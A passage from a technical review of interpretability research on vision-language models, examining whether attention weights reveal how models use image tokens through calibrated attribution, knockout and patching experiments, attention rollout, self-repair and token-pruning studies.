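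Sharp attention didn't predict correct answers, but masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues report no control in which they masked a random 30% of patches, although they ran random controls for their experiments on individual neurons. Without that control, the losses show that the models needed something in those patches, but not that attention had found the most important ones. As a rough comparison, LLaVA lost 2.6 points on Fan and colleagues' benchmarks when they randomly removed a similar share of its image tokens.

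*Seeing but Not Believing* measures where attention falls, while Mann and colleagues measure how concentrated it is. In both studies, attention can mark where the relevant information is without showing whether the model used it correctly. The total amount of attention is no better a guide, since Wu and colleagues found the greatest dependence on the image where MDI was highest.

Attention may still help predict errors when combined with other signals. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) trains a small network on the changes in attention between neighbouring layers (31 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B). The network also receives the probability of the answer before and after masking, so its success can't be credited to attention alone.

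### Fitting attention to the effects of deletion

The best case for attention as evidence comes from a method that learns to estimate influence from the weights instead of assuming they measure it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define the influence of a piece of text by how much deleting it from the prompt lowers the probability of the model's original answer. Measuring this directly takes many runs for every new prompt, so they trained a formula to predict it from attention.

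The formula gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$. If $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention that the generated words give to source $i$ in that head, the predicted influence of the source is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\, a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and, 32 times for each example, deleted a random half of the prompt's sources by blocking all attention to them. They chose the coefficients so that the summed influence of the remaining sources followed the measured probability of the answer as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but the coefficients then work for new prompts without further deletions.

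The coefficients matter because the source that gets more attention on average may have less influence on the answer. Suppose one head gives source A a weight of 0.5 and source B 0.1, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.7. On average, B gets more attention (0.4 against 0.3). But suppose B is a sink, so deleting it has no effect, while deleting A lowers the log-probability of the answer by 2. Multiplying the first head's weights by 4.12 and the second's by −0.59, then adding the results for each source, reproduces both effects. With only two sources, a perfect fit is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that attention reflects influence. If the same coefficients also predict the effects of deletions in thousands of other prompts, the first head's attention is a useful sign of influence.

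Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on three text models. It predicted the effects of deletions better than gradients or attention averaged over heads, and about as well as fitting a separate model to many deletions for each prompt. Plain averages did quite badly in Phi-3.5-mini. In one of its answers, which gave the distances of three field goals in a football match, the average gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary word, while the trained method gave high scores to words related to the answer. The method's coefficients worked about as well when trained on general instructions as when trained on the task itself.

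Calibration matters because it relates the weights to something the researchers measured. A raw weight of 0.1 has no fixed meaning, since its effect depends on the value vector, the other heads and the later layers. The fitted coefficient can account for much of this if these factors have a similar influence across prompts. When their influence varies, the predictions visibly fail on new examples, a check that a plain attention map doesn't provide.

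### Calibrated attention on image tokens

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* used head attribution to estimate each head's contribution in ten models that had to name the main object in a photograph. It cut a head off from the image by replacing the image keys and values with average ones. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a head's contribution did not correlate significantly with how much attention it gave to the image. Some early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

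This seems to conflict with Bi and colleagues' finding that masking early heads with high image attention greatly lowers accuracy. But masking whole heads also disrupts how they process text, while substituting average keys and values removes only the details of the image and still leaves something to absorb attention weight.

Attention was more informative about individual image tokens. The study estimated each token's contribution in the same way, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.70 with a weighted attention map. But many tokens with high attention contributed little.

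In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the trained approach directly to image tokens. Their method, vStream, groups the tokens into 16 to 128 regions that roughly follow objects or blocks of text. It blocks attention to random sets of regions, measures how much less probable each step of the model's written reasoning becomes, and fits one coefficient per attention head. As in the text version, training used 2,000 examples with 32 sets of deletions each, and it took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

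The table gives results for two of the four models. The first score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of random deletions. The second is the fall in log-probability after deleting the five regions with the highest predicted influence.

| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: correlation | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: fall | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking: correlation | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking: fall |
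|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Attention averaged over layers and heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| AttnLRP, a gradient-based method | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Random scores probably reach 0.31 because the sum of positive scores grows with the number of regions left in place, and so does the probability of the original text. Plain attention is therefore only a little better than random scores. When attention weights are combined using fitted coefficients, they match a method that takes about a hundred times as long. Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex network brought no improvement.

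So calibration against interventions works for image tokens, at least in these models. Neither study tested it on sound, graphs or time series. The regions could be nodes or groups of neighbours in a graph, and words or short stretches of sound in a recording.

The calibrated scores still predict how much a region influences the answer, not whether the answer is correct. If a model misreads a 7 on a receipt as a 1, blocking the digit should make the "1" less probable, so the region's high score would be accurate even though the answer is wrong. Kang, Han and colleagues also trained only on examples with correct final answers, so the coefficients may be less accurate for the errors that a user most wants to understand.

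The choice of intervention also matters, because coefficients fitted to deletions would give a high score to a token like G-Retriever's, which the model needed even though it could come from any graph. To predict use, one could instead fit the coefficients to swaps, replacing a region or node with one from another input and measuring how the answer changes.

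## Blocking and swapping to find the route from image to answer

When a model answers "yellow" to a question about the bananas in a photograph, the colour may have reached the answer position by two routes. The answer position may have attended to the image tokens (the direct route) or to question tokens that had already taken up the colour (the text-mediated route). Attention weights from the answer position to the image tokens measure only the direct route.

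Researchers look for the route from image to answer by blocking some of the model's attention or by swapping hidden states between two runs. Blocking, called knockout, tests whether the model can work without a route. Swapping, called patching, tests whether the model normally uses it. The two tests can give different results, which explains much of a disagreement about how models use images.

### How a knockout works

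In every layer, the model adds the causal mask $M$ to the attention scores before the softmax. A knockout extends this mask to a set $r$ of pairs, each consisting of a reading position $i$ and a position $j$ that it may no longer read:

$$\hat{M}_{ij}^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } (i,j) \in r \\ M_{ij}^{(\ell)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$r$ blocks the direct route when it pairs the last prompt token with every image token. The text-mediated route has two steps, and a researcher can block it at either one, by stopping the question tokens from attending to the image or by stopping the last token from attending to the question tokens.

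The softmax spreads the blocked weight over the remaining positions, as it does when a sink is removed. A knockout in one layer leaves the route open in the others, so most studies block several neighbouring layers or all of them.

If blocking attention makes accuracy fall sharply, the model relied on something that attention provided. A small fall is ambiguous, because the model may never have used the route or may have had the same information from somewhere else.

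### How patching works

Patching needs two inputs with the same question and different images, such as a photograph of yellow bananas and a copy in which they are green. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the green bananas and store the hidden states.
2. Run it on the yellow bananas as far as layer $\ell$.
3. At chosen positions, such as the question tokens, replace the hidden states with the stored ones from the same layer.
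4. Let the model finish, and check whether the answer moves from "yellow" to "green".

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure this movement with a restoration score. The score compares three probabilities that the model gives to the other image's correct answer, here "green": $p_{\text{original}}$ with the original image, $p_{\text{other}}$ with the other image, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ with the original image after the replacement. Then

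$$\text{Restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.05 for the yellow bananas and 0.85 for the green ones, and patching raises the first probability to 0.65, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Salazar and colleagues clip scores to the range 0 to 1 and use only pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly.

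Patching the image tokens at layer 10 shows whether the answer still depends on them after that layer. But it can't separate the two routes, because the question tokens can pick up the new colour in later layers and pass it on. Patching the question tokens is more informative because they then carry "green" while the image tokens carry "yellow", so the answer shows which of them the model reads. Patching the question tokens in every layer maintains this conflict throughout the model.

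Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* that a patch can also transfer something other than the answer. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B images of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They then replaced the last token's state with its state from a second run, which used different colours and asked about a different direction. At layers up to 19, this changed nothing. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour in the original image at the place the second question had asked about. From layer 23 on, it named the colour from the second image.

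The last token therefore held the square's position first and its colour only later. A restoration score for the other image's colour would be close to zero at layers 20 to 22, even though the patch changed the answer.

### Correct answers with no attention to the image

One of Salazar and colleagues' knockouts shows that attention from the answer position to the image can matter little, even when the answer depends on the image. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B where one object was in relation to another in 1,846 natural images. It answered 85.1% correctly, but only 26.4% when they replaced the image with a black one. When they blocked all attention from the last prompt token to the image, in every layer, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

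A chart of attention from that position would show zero attention to the image at every layer. Yet the image accounted for about 57 points of accuracy, so its information must have travelled through other positions, such as the words for the two objects. Attention to those words would appear on the chart as attention to text.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to include such indirect flow by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, with one row for each reading position. The residual stream also carries each position's own state forward, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

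$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(\ell)} + I\right), \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \tilde{A}^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The row of $R^{(\ell)}$ for the last token is an estimate of how much each input position has contributed to it by layer $\ell$.

Suppose a model has two layers and three positions: an image token, a question token and the last token. The last token gives the image a weight of only 0.02 in each layer. In layer 1, however, the question token gives the image 0.6, and in layer 2 the last token gives the question token 0.8. After the mixing, these weights are halved, and the last token keeps 0.59 for itself in layer 2. Rollout therefore credits the image with

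$$0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.59 \times 0.01 \approx 0.136$$

This is almost seven times the direct weight, and nearly all of it comes through the question token.

In a deep model with an attention sink at the first token, the multiplication assigns nearly all the credit to that token. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If every other position gives the first token 60% of its attention in each layer, rollout moves 30% of the remaining credit to it per layer. After 32 layers, $0.7^{32}$, or about 0.00001, of the credit is left for the image and the question together.

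Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. For example, one head may copy a cup's position in the image to the token "cup", while a second head reads from that token only that it is a noun. Rollout multiplies the two heads' attention weights as though the second head also passed on the position. It can therefore suggest a route, but an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it.

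### Earlier studies found different routes

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5. They wrote 100 questions such as "What is on the bed?", began the model's answer with "It is a", and looked at the next token. They then blocked the last token from attending to the object's image tokens and their immediate neighbours. Blocking this attention in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of the original, while blocking it in the first ten layers had no effect. They concluded that the last token extracts information about the object directly from the image in the middle to late layers.

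They also tested an idea from earlier work, that the model gathers image information in the bottom row of image tokens before using it. Stopping that row from attending to the rest of the image made no difference.

The model kept 67% of its performance when the object's tokens were blocked in all layers, but replacing the same tokens with an average image vector turned 87% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Much of the information about the object must therefore have been able to reach the answer through other positions. Neo and colleagues did not block the question tokens from attending to the object, so they couldn't compare the two routes.

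Zhang, Yadav and colleagues made that comparison in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about photographs, with about 920 examples of each type. Each knockout covered nine layers, and they measured the relative change in the probability of the answer.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered this probability by about 60% on average when the window covered the first few layers. The same blocking in a window around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the question types and by less for the other two. Blocking the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30% in the middle layers. But blocking the last token from attending to the image had almost no effect, except a slight one on open questions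 about an object's attributes.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the two drops as two stages, in which the question tokens first take up general information from the whole image and then details of the relevant objects. In support, they found that the early drop came mainly from patches outside those objects and the later drop mainly from patches inside them.

Part of the early drop, though, may come from removing tokens that absorb attention weight, as in *VisiPruner*'s test on the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, rather than from stopping a transfer of visual information.

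Salazar and colleagues cite a third study, by Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2025), which also used knockouts. It showed that text tokens hold global information about the image that enables the model to describe it. This supports the text-mediated route for descriptions, but it doesn't show that the model names a single object the same way.

### Which source the answer follows

Salazar and colleagues used patching to test both routes on three tasks. The model names an object in the recognition task, states where one object is relative to another in the spatial relations task, and states where an object is in the image in the localization task. Each task had a synthetic version, with 400 images of coloured shapes on a white background, and a version with natural images.

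For the synthetic pairs, the researchers changed only the shape or its position. For natural recognition, they paired different images that had the same question, such as "What is the person holding?" For the other two natural tasks, they mirrored the image, so that "left" became "right". They then patched the question tokens in all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and counted which source the answer followed:

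| Task | Images | Pairs | Answer follows the image tokens | Answer follows the question tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Recognition | Natural | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relations | Natural | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localization | Synthetic | 200 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Localization | Natural | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

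The model therefore names objects by the direct route and judges spatial relations by the text-mediated one. The results of patching one layer at a time support this. For object recognition, patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens gave a high restoration score through most of the model. For spatial relations, patching affected the answer at the image tokens in early layers, at the question tokens in middle layers and at the last token near the end. After the information had moved to the question tokens, changing the image tokens no longer changed the answer.

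The model uses the direct route to localize objects in synthetic images and the text-mediated route in natural ones. Salazar and colleagues suggest that a natural scene contains distractors, so the model first has to find the relevant object. A synthetic localization image contains just one shape, so the model can give its position without identifying it.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They identified the attention heads that mattered most for recognizing objects and those that mattered most for drawing boxes around them. The two sets overlapped little, but switching off the recognition heads also made the boxes much less accurate. This suggests that a model identifies an object before it locates it.

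The synthetic and natural versions differ in other ways, however. The natural pairs involve only left and right, while the synthetic pairs also include top and bottom. The scoring also matters more for the synthetic images, because it considers only the four permitted words. Without that restriction, the model's first choice was "center" for 184 of the 400 images. Adding distractor shapes to the synthetic images, and changing nothing else, would test the explanation more directly.

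The pattern in Qwen3-VL-4B also holds in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, although the 8-billion version followed the question tokens in only 79.5% of synthetic relations. InternVL3.5-4B shows the same pattern. LLaVA-1.5-7B differs in localization, where it uses the text-mediated route for synthetic images too.

### Answer choices change the route, paraphrases don't

The results above come from prompts that ask for a single word. Salazar and colleagues also used prompts that list the possible answers, such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle". Qwen3-VL-4B recognized every synthetic shape correctly with either prompt. But with the list, patching the question tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer, which it never did without the list. The same shift towards the text-mediated route occurred with natural images. In the other two tasks, the list changed the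 restoration scores somewhat but not the main route.

A plausible reason is that the list puts the word "star" in the prompt after the image. That word's position can attend to the image and pick up the information that it contains a star, so the last token only has to find the matching word. An open question has no such position. Salazar and colleagues did not test this explanation, but patching each listed word separately would.

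Paraphrases had no comparable effect. For synthetic recognition, the answer followed the image in 100% of cases with each of four wordings, including "Which object is shown in the image?" For relations, the share that followed the question tokens stayed between 86.5% and 98% across four wordings and both kinds of image. For natural localization, it stayed between 83.7% and 93.5%. The route evidently depends on what the prompt requires more than on how it is worded. (GTEval found that rewording can lower a graph model's accuracy, but it did not measure routes.)

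This partly explains the earlier disagreement. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about single objects, for which patching suggests the direct route. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types offer two answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" Two others involve comparing objects or combining conditions, which is probably similar to judging spatial relations. The last type includes localization questions about natural images, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

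It also means a multiple-choice benchmark may not show how a model handles the same question without answer options. A study could find that attention from the answer position to the image is unimportant merely because its prompts list the answers.

### Knockouts can start a fallback

Salazar and colleagues ran knockouts on the same tasks, blocking each step in all layers. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy, in percentage points:

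| Task | Images | Last token can't attend to image | Question tokens can't attend to image | Last token can't attend to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Natural | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
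| Localization | Natural | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching had shown that the model uses the direct route for recognition, but blocking that route did not lower recognition accuracy. Someone who had run only the blocking experiment would have concluded that the route is irrelevant.

A further experiment shows that the model could often answer using only the image information in the question tokens. The researchers replaced the image with random noise and patched the question tokens in every layer with their states from a run on the real image, so that only these tokens carried information about it. The model still gave the right answer for all synthetic shapes and for 81.9% of the natural recognition questions it had originally answered correctly. With a black image instead of noise, the figure for natural recognition was 91.7%.

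The question tokens therefore hold a usable copy of the object's identity that the model normally doesn't use when it answers an open recognition question. Because of the causal mask, the question tokens can't attend to the last token, so blocking the last token's attention to the image can't change the question tokens' hidden states. The copy is present even without the knockout, which only makes the last token rely on it.

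Rollout would be misleading here too. The question tokens attend to the image and the last token attends to the question tokens, so multiplying the weights attributes influence to the image through the question tokens, even though that route has no measurable effect on the open answer.

Salazar and colleagues describe the text-mediated route as the fallback, but their figures suggest that another route can also back up the text-mediated one. For synthetic relations, 98% of answers followed the question tokens, yet stopping those tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points. The model must have got most of the information another way, either directly or through the special tokens that mark the parts of a prompt, which these knockouts left untouched. The special tokens may also explain why accuracy barely fell when the last token could not attend to the question.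 Blocking the direct route, the question tokens and the special tokens together would show whether any other route remains.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues come closer to such a test. They stopped every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, which blocks both routes in the chosen layers. When they did this in four layers at a time, the losses were largest in the early to middle layers of two LLaVA models and in the middle to later layers of InternVL3.5-8B. This shows at which depths information from the object is taken up, but not which tokens receive it.

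### LLaVA fits the explanation less well

The knockouts gave a different result in LLaVA models, the subject of the earlier disagreement. When Salazar and colleagues stopped LLaVA-1.5-7B's question tokens from attending to the image, its accuracy on synthetic recognition fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only half a point. However, the researchers report that patching gives much the same pattern in this model as in Qwen, with a direct route for recognition, even though the knockout figures look like strong evidence for the text-mediated route.

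The two results can both be right, because patching detects only information that differs between the two images. Each synthetic recognition image shows one shape on a white background. If the question tokens depend on something that all such images share, a knockout removes it but patching does not. The question tokens may need image tokens to absorb attention weight in the first layer, as *VisiPruner* found for this model. The accuracy measure can't rule this out, because the answer is taken to be the most probable of four shape names, so a model that had stopped working properly would still score about 25%.

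One could test this by leaving the question tokens' attention intact and replacing the image's keys and values with averages, as *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* did for individual heads. If the model could still recognize the shape, the drop in performance under knockout would have come from the missing tokens rather than the missing information about the shape.

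### Self-repair in text-only models

Text-only models also compensate for blocked components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the answer's logit, its score before the final softmax. When they did this to middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward networks that normally reduce the leading word's score reduced it less.

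Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on general text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the part of a removed head's contribution that does not appear as a drop in the output. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied widely between prompts, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

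Some of this repair needs no backup component. Before the final output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output often makes the stream smaller, so the division makes the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the repair.

Salazar and colleagues regard the fallback in image models as a stronger form of self-repair, because accuracy stays almost unchanged. But accuracy is a less sensitive measure than a logit. If the correct answer's logit leads by 10 and the blocked component supplied 6 of that, the lead is 8.2 with 70% repair and 4 with none, and the answer is correct either way. Comparing the two effects fairly would require measuring logits in the image models too. McGrath and colleagues similarly conclude that a weak effect from a knockout doesn't show that the component is unimportant.

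### Longer answers and other tasks

Salazar and colleagues tested three tasks, each with a single-token answer. To approximate a longer answer, they supplied its opening words, such as "The cup is located at the", and patched those words along with the question. The preferred routes stayed the same. These results cover the step at which the model gives the position or the name, but not a long description or a chain of reasoning, in which earlier words of the answer can also carry image information.

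The method also treats all question tokens as one group, so it doesn't identify the words or attention heads that carry the information. Because it uses only pairs that the model answers correctly, it can't show whether wrong answers come from a different route.

The fallback may be weaker in longer answers. When Gupta and colleagues blocked attention to the image only at the point where a model named a fruit partway through an answer, accuracy fell by 19 to 59 points. But their prompts also contained an arithmetic puzzle, and they tested other models, so answer length may not be the reason. Running both kinds of prompt on one model, with patching as well as knockouts, would show whether the route changes or only the fallback fails.

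## Removing inserted tokens at different depths

A removal test deletes the image tokens partway through the layers and measures how accuracy changes, whereas a knockout leaves them in the sequence but blocks attention to them. Many removal tests come from work on pruning, which discards image tokens to save computation. Some use models whose attention other studies have measured.

### What a harmless removal proves

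Suppose a model runs normally up to layer $\ell$ and then loses all its image tokens, so that the remaining layers have only the text positions. Let $a_\ell$ be its accuracy in that case, $a_{\text{full}}$ its accuracy with the tokens in every layer, and $a_{\text{none}}$ its accuracy without the image. The benefit of the image then has two parts:

$$a_{\text{full}} - a_{\text{none}} = (a_{\text{full}} - a_\ell) + (a_\ell - a_{\text{none}})$$

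The difference $a_{\text{full}} - a_\ell$ measures how much accuracy drops when direct access to the image ends at layer $\ell$. The difference $a_\ell - a_{\text{none}}$ measures how much accuracy improves because of information the text positions had already received from the image. If accuracy is 80% with the image, 50% without it and 79% after removal at layer 20, the image adds 30 points and removing it at layer 20 loses only one. Nearly all of the information behind that gain had therefore moved to the text positions by layer 20.

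A harmless removal therefore shows only that the later layers don't need direct access to the image tokens. The model may still have used the image, and the later layers may still use the tokens when they are present. When the tokens are removed, the model may instead use a copy of the image information in the question tokens that it normally doesn't use, as Salazar and colleagues found for object names.

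*Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (2024) tested whether image information had moved to the text positions. Removing all image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16, halfway through the model, left its score close to the original. When the model instead processed a misleading image for those first 16 layers, it scored lower than with no visual information. The misleading image had already affected the text positions, so removing its tokens didn't reverse the effect.

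The score without an image matters because models do almost as well on some benchmarks without one. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to LLaVA-1.5-7B early enough to leave an average of 64 image tokens per layer, which works out to removal after three or four layers. The score on POPE fell from 85.9 to 25.2. The score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell only from 69.5 to 65.2, so removal at almost any depth would look harmless on that benchmark.

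If removing tokens that receive high attention does no harm, that is evidence against treating attention as a sign of what the model needs. Harm from removing tokens that receive little attention is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the image or the deletion may have disturbed something else. Deleting random tokens, or applying the same deletion to a less visual task, can help separate these explanations.

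### FastV and the low attention after layer 2

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) found that after the first two layers of a 32-layer model, the system instructions received 85% of the attention, and a token there got 472 times as much as an image token on average. It concluded that deep layers process image tokens inefficiently and that many of them could be removed. FastV, the pruning method based on this finding, ranks the image tokens at a chosen layer by the average attention they receive from all other tokens, then deletes the lowest-ranked ones for the rest of the computation.

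These are its results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with tokens deleted after layer 2. On Nocaps and Flickr30k, the model writes captions, which are scored by their similarity to human ones. The other two benchmarks test question answering.

| Image tokens deleted | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
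| 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |

Deleting half the tokens had almost no effect on the scores and reduced computation by 45%. Deleting 90% made the captions much worse but left the MMMU score unchanged. Waiting until layer 5 to delete the 90% raised the average of the four scores from 55.2 to 63.1, which is consistent with the text positions still gathering image information in layers 3 to 5.

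In the paper's random baseline, which used a retrained copy of the model, deleting a random half of the image tokens gave scores at most 1.7 points below those from deleting tokens by attention ranking. The success at 50% therefore came mostly from redundancy among the image tokens, and little of it came from choosing the ones that received low attention.

Another of its tests shows that removing tokens can do damage unrelated to the loss of content. Deleting the first half of the system instructions cut the Nocaps score from 100.3 to 17.5 and left the model unable to give valid answers on A-OKVQA and MMMU. Those tokens contain nothing about the picture, but they include the start of the sequence, so the deletion probably removed the text sink. Attention and removal both indicate that these tokens matter, but neither is evidence that they carry information about the image.

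Later work narrowed the claim that half the image tokens are dispensable after layer 2:

- *Reading text.* *S²Prune* (2026) applied FastV to LLaVA-OneVision-7B and kept 160 of 729 image tokens. The score on OCRBench fell from 49.7 to 24.9, while MMMU fell only from 45.3 to 44.3.
- *Finding objects.* *Feather the Throttle* (2024) found FastV far behind other pruning methods at locating objects, though close to them on general questions. Leaving position encoding out of the attention scores used for ranking improved the results substantially. Early attention evidently ranks patches partly by where they come in the sequence, which fits *VisiPruner*'s finding that the first layer favours the lower half of the image.
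- *Random selection.* Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report that many pruning methods do worse than choosing tokens at random.

Comparison with a random baseline can also show that a selection method has found important tokens. *Bifocal* (2026) tested this on tasks that ask for a box around a described object. It deleted equal numbers of the 576 image tokens, either at random or by choosing those related to the question. At low deletion rates, random deletion had little effect, but deleting the question-related tokens sharply lowered accuracy. At high rates, the choice of tokens mattered much less because so much of the image was gone.

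### How deep the need for image tokens goes

Wu, Wang and colleagues compared pruning methods with random deletion at each depth. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 90% of image tokens deleted, no method beat random deletion at layers 16 to 20 on three benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random deletion became competitive after layer 21 on MME, a broad test of perception and knowledge, and after layer 24 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs.

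They explain this with a measure of each token's information. At a given layer, they delete all image tokens except one, then delete that one too and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the size of the fall varies a lot between tokens in early layers and shrinks towards zero in deeper ones. If no token has much left to contribute, ranking tokens by attention can't pick out useful ones.

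The measure has two weaknesses. It tests each token separately, so two patches that each hold half a word may both seem useless. It also uses the correct answer to score tokens. Deleting the 75% of tokens with the lowest scores at layer 10 raised the MME score by 27.8%, which the researchers suggest may mean that such tokens distract the model. But the method had kept the tokens that pushed the model towards the correct answer, so a gain was likely even if the deleted tokens did not distract the model.

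Deleting every image token avoids both problems. Performance stopped depending on the tokens at these approximate layers:

| Model | General questions | Reading text in images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 27 |

*VisiPruner*'s result for LLaVA-1.5-7B fits this pattern. Removing all image tokens from layer 26 onward lowered the model's GQA score only from 61.95 to 61.91.

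Keeping a few image tokens in the deep layers can help a model read text in images, even if those tokens are chosen at random. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wu, Wang and colleagues used an existing pruning method in the early layers, then deleted either a random subset or all of the remaining image tokens in later layers, keeping the overall number of tokens the same. TextVQA accuracy was 82.7% with random deletion and 76.3% with complete deletion, so the later layers still used some information from the image.

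In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) marked the relevant region in 1,000 TextVQA images and found that LLaVA-1.5's attention to it rose gradually with depth across the 32 layers. Yet removing all the image tokens from about layer 24 onward does not hurt performance on the same benchmark. This is evidence against using attention to measure whether a layer needs the image, because attention can still fall on the right region after the necessary information has moved to the text positions.

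### Blanking the image one layer at a time

Song and colleagues also set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at a single layer, repeating this for each layer in seven models and on six sets of questions. This keeps the tokens' positions in the sequence but removes the information stored there. Zeroing the tokens at certain early layers almost destroyed performance. The effect weakened with depth, and accuracy was mostly stable when the tokens were zeroed beyond layers 18 to 20. The layers where zeroing did the most damage were at similar depths in all seven models.

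However, blanking the image at one deep layer lowered accuracy again in LLaVA-1.5 (around layer 29), LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA. The researchers call this a "review" and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. At layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, the attention pattern also became less similar to the final layer's. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL showed no late review.

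The problem with this interpretation is that the residual stream carries hidden states upward, so blanking an image token at layer 25 also removes what it held from layer 29. If the model needed to attend to the token at layer 29, blanking it at layer 25 should hurt about as much as blanking it at layer 29. This objection would fail if the original states were restored after the blanked layer, but the paper doesn't mention restoring them.

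*VisiPruner* removed the image tokens from layer 26 onward, including layer 29, and this barely changed LLaVA-1.5's score on GQA, one of Song and colleagues' six datasets. This is further evidence that the model does not need to use the image a second time. Skipping image processing only at layer 26 and resuming it in later layers lowered the score slightly more, to 61.40, so an interruption can hurt more than complete removal. Vectors that have just been set to zero are unlike anything layer 29 received in training, whereas vectors zeroed several layers earlier have had time to take in information from the preceding text. This may explain the late drop even if the model does not use the image again. Replacing the image states at layer 29 with those from another picture would better test whether it does.

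Song and colleagues also read answers directly from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy was almost zero before layer 18 and rose afterwards, and they take this as the point where the model has combined image and text. But a layer can hold the colour of the bananas in a form that the output step can't yet turn into a word, so the experiment is better evidence of when the answer becomes readable than of when image information is transferred.

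### Removal during long reasoning

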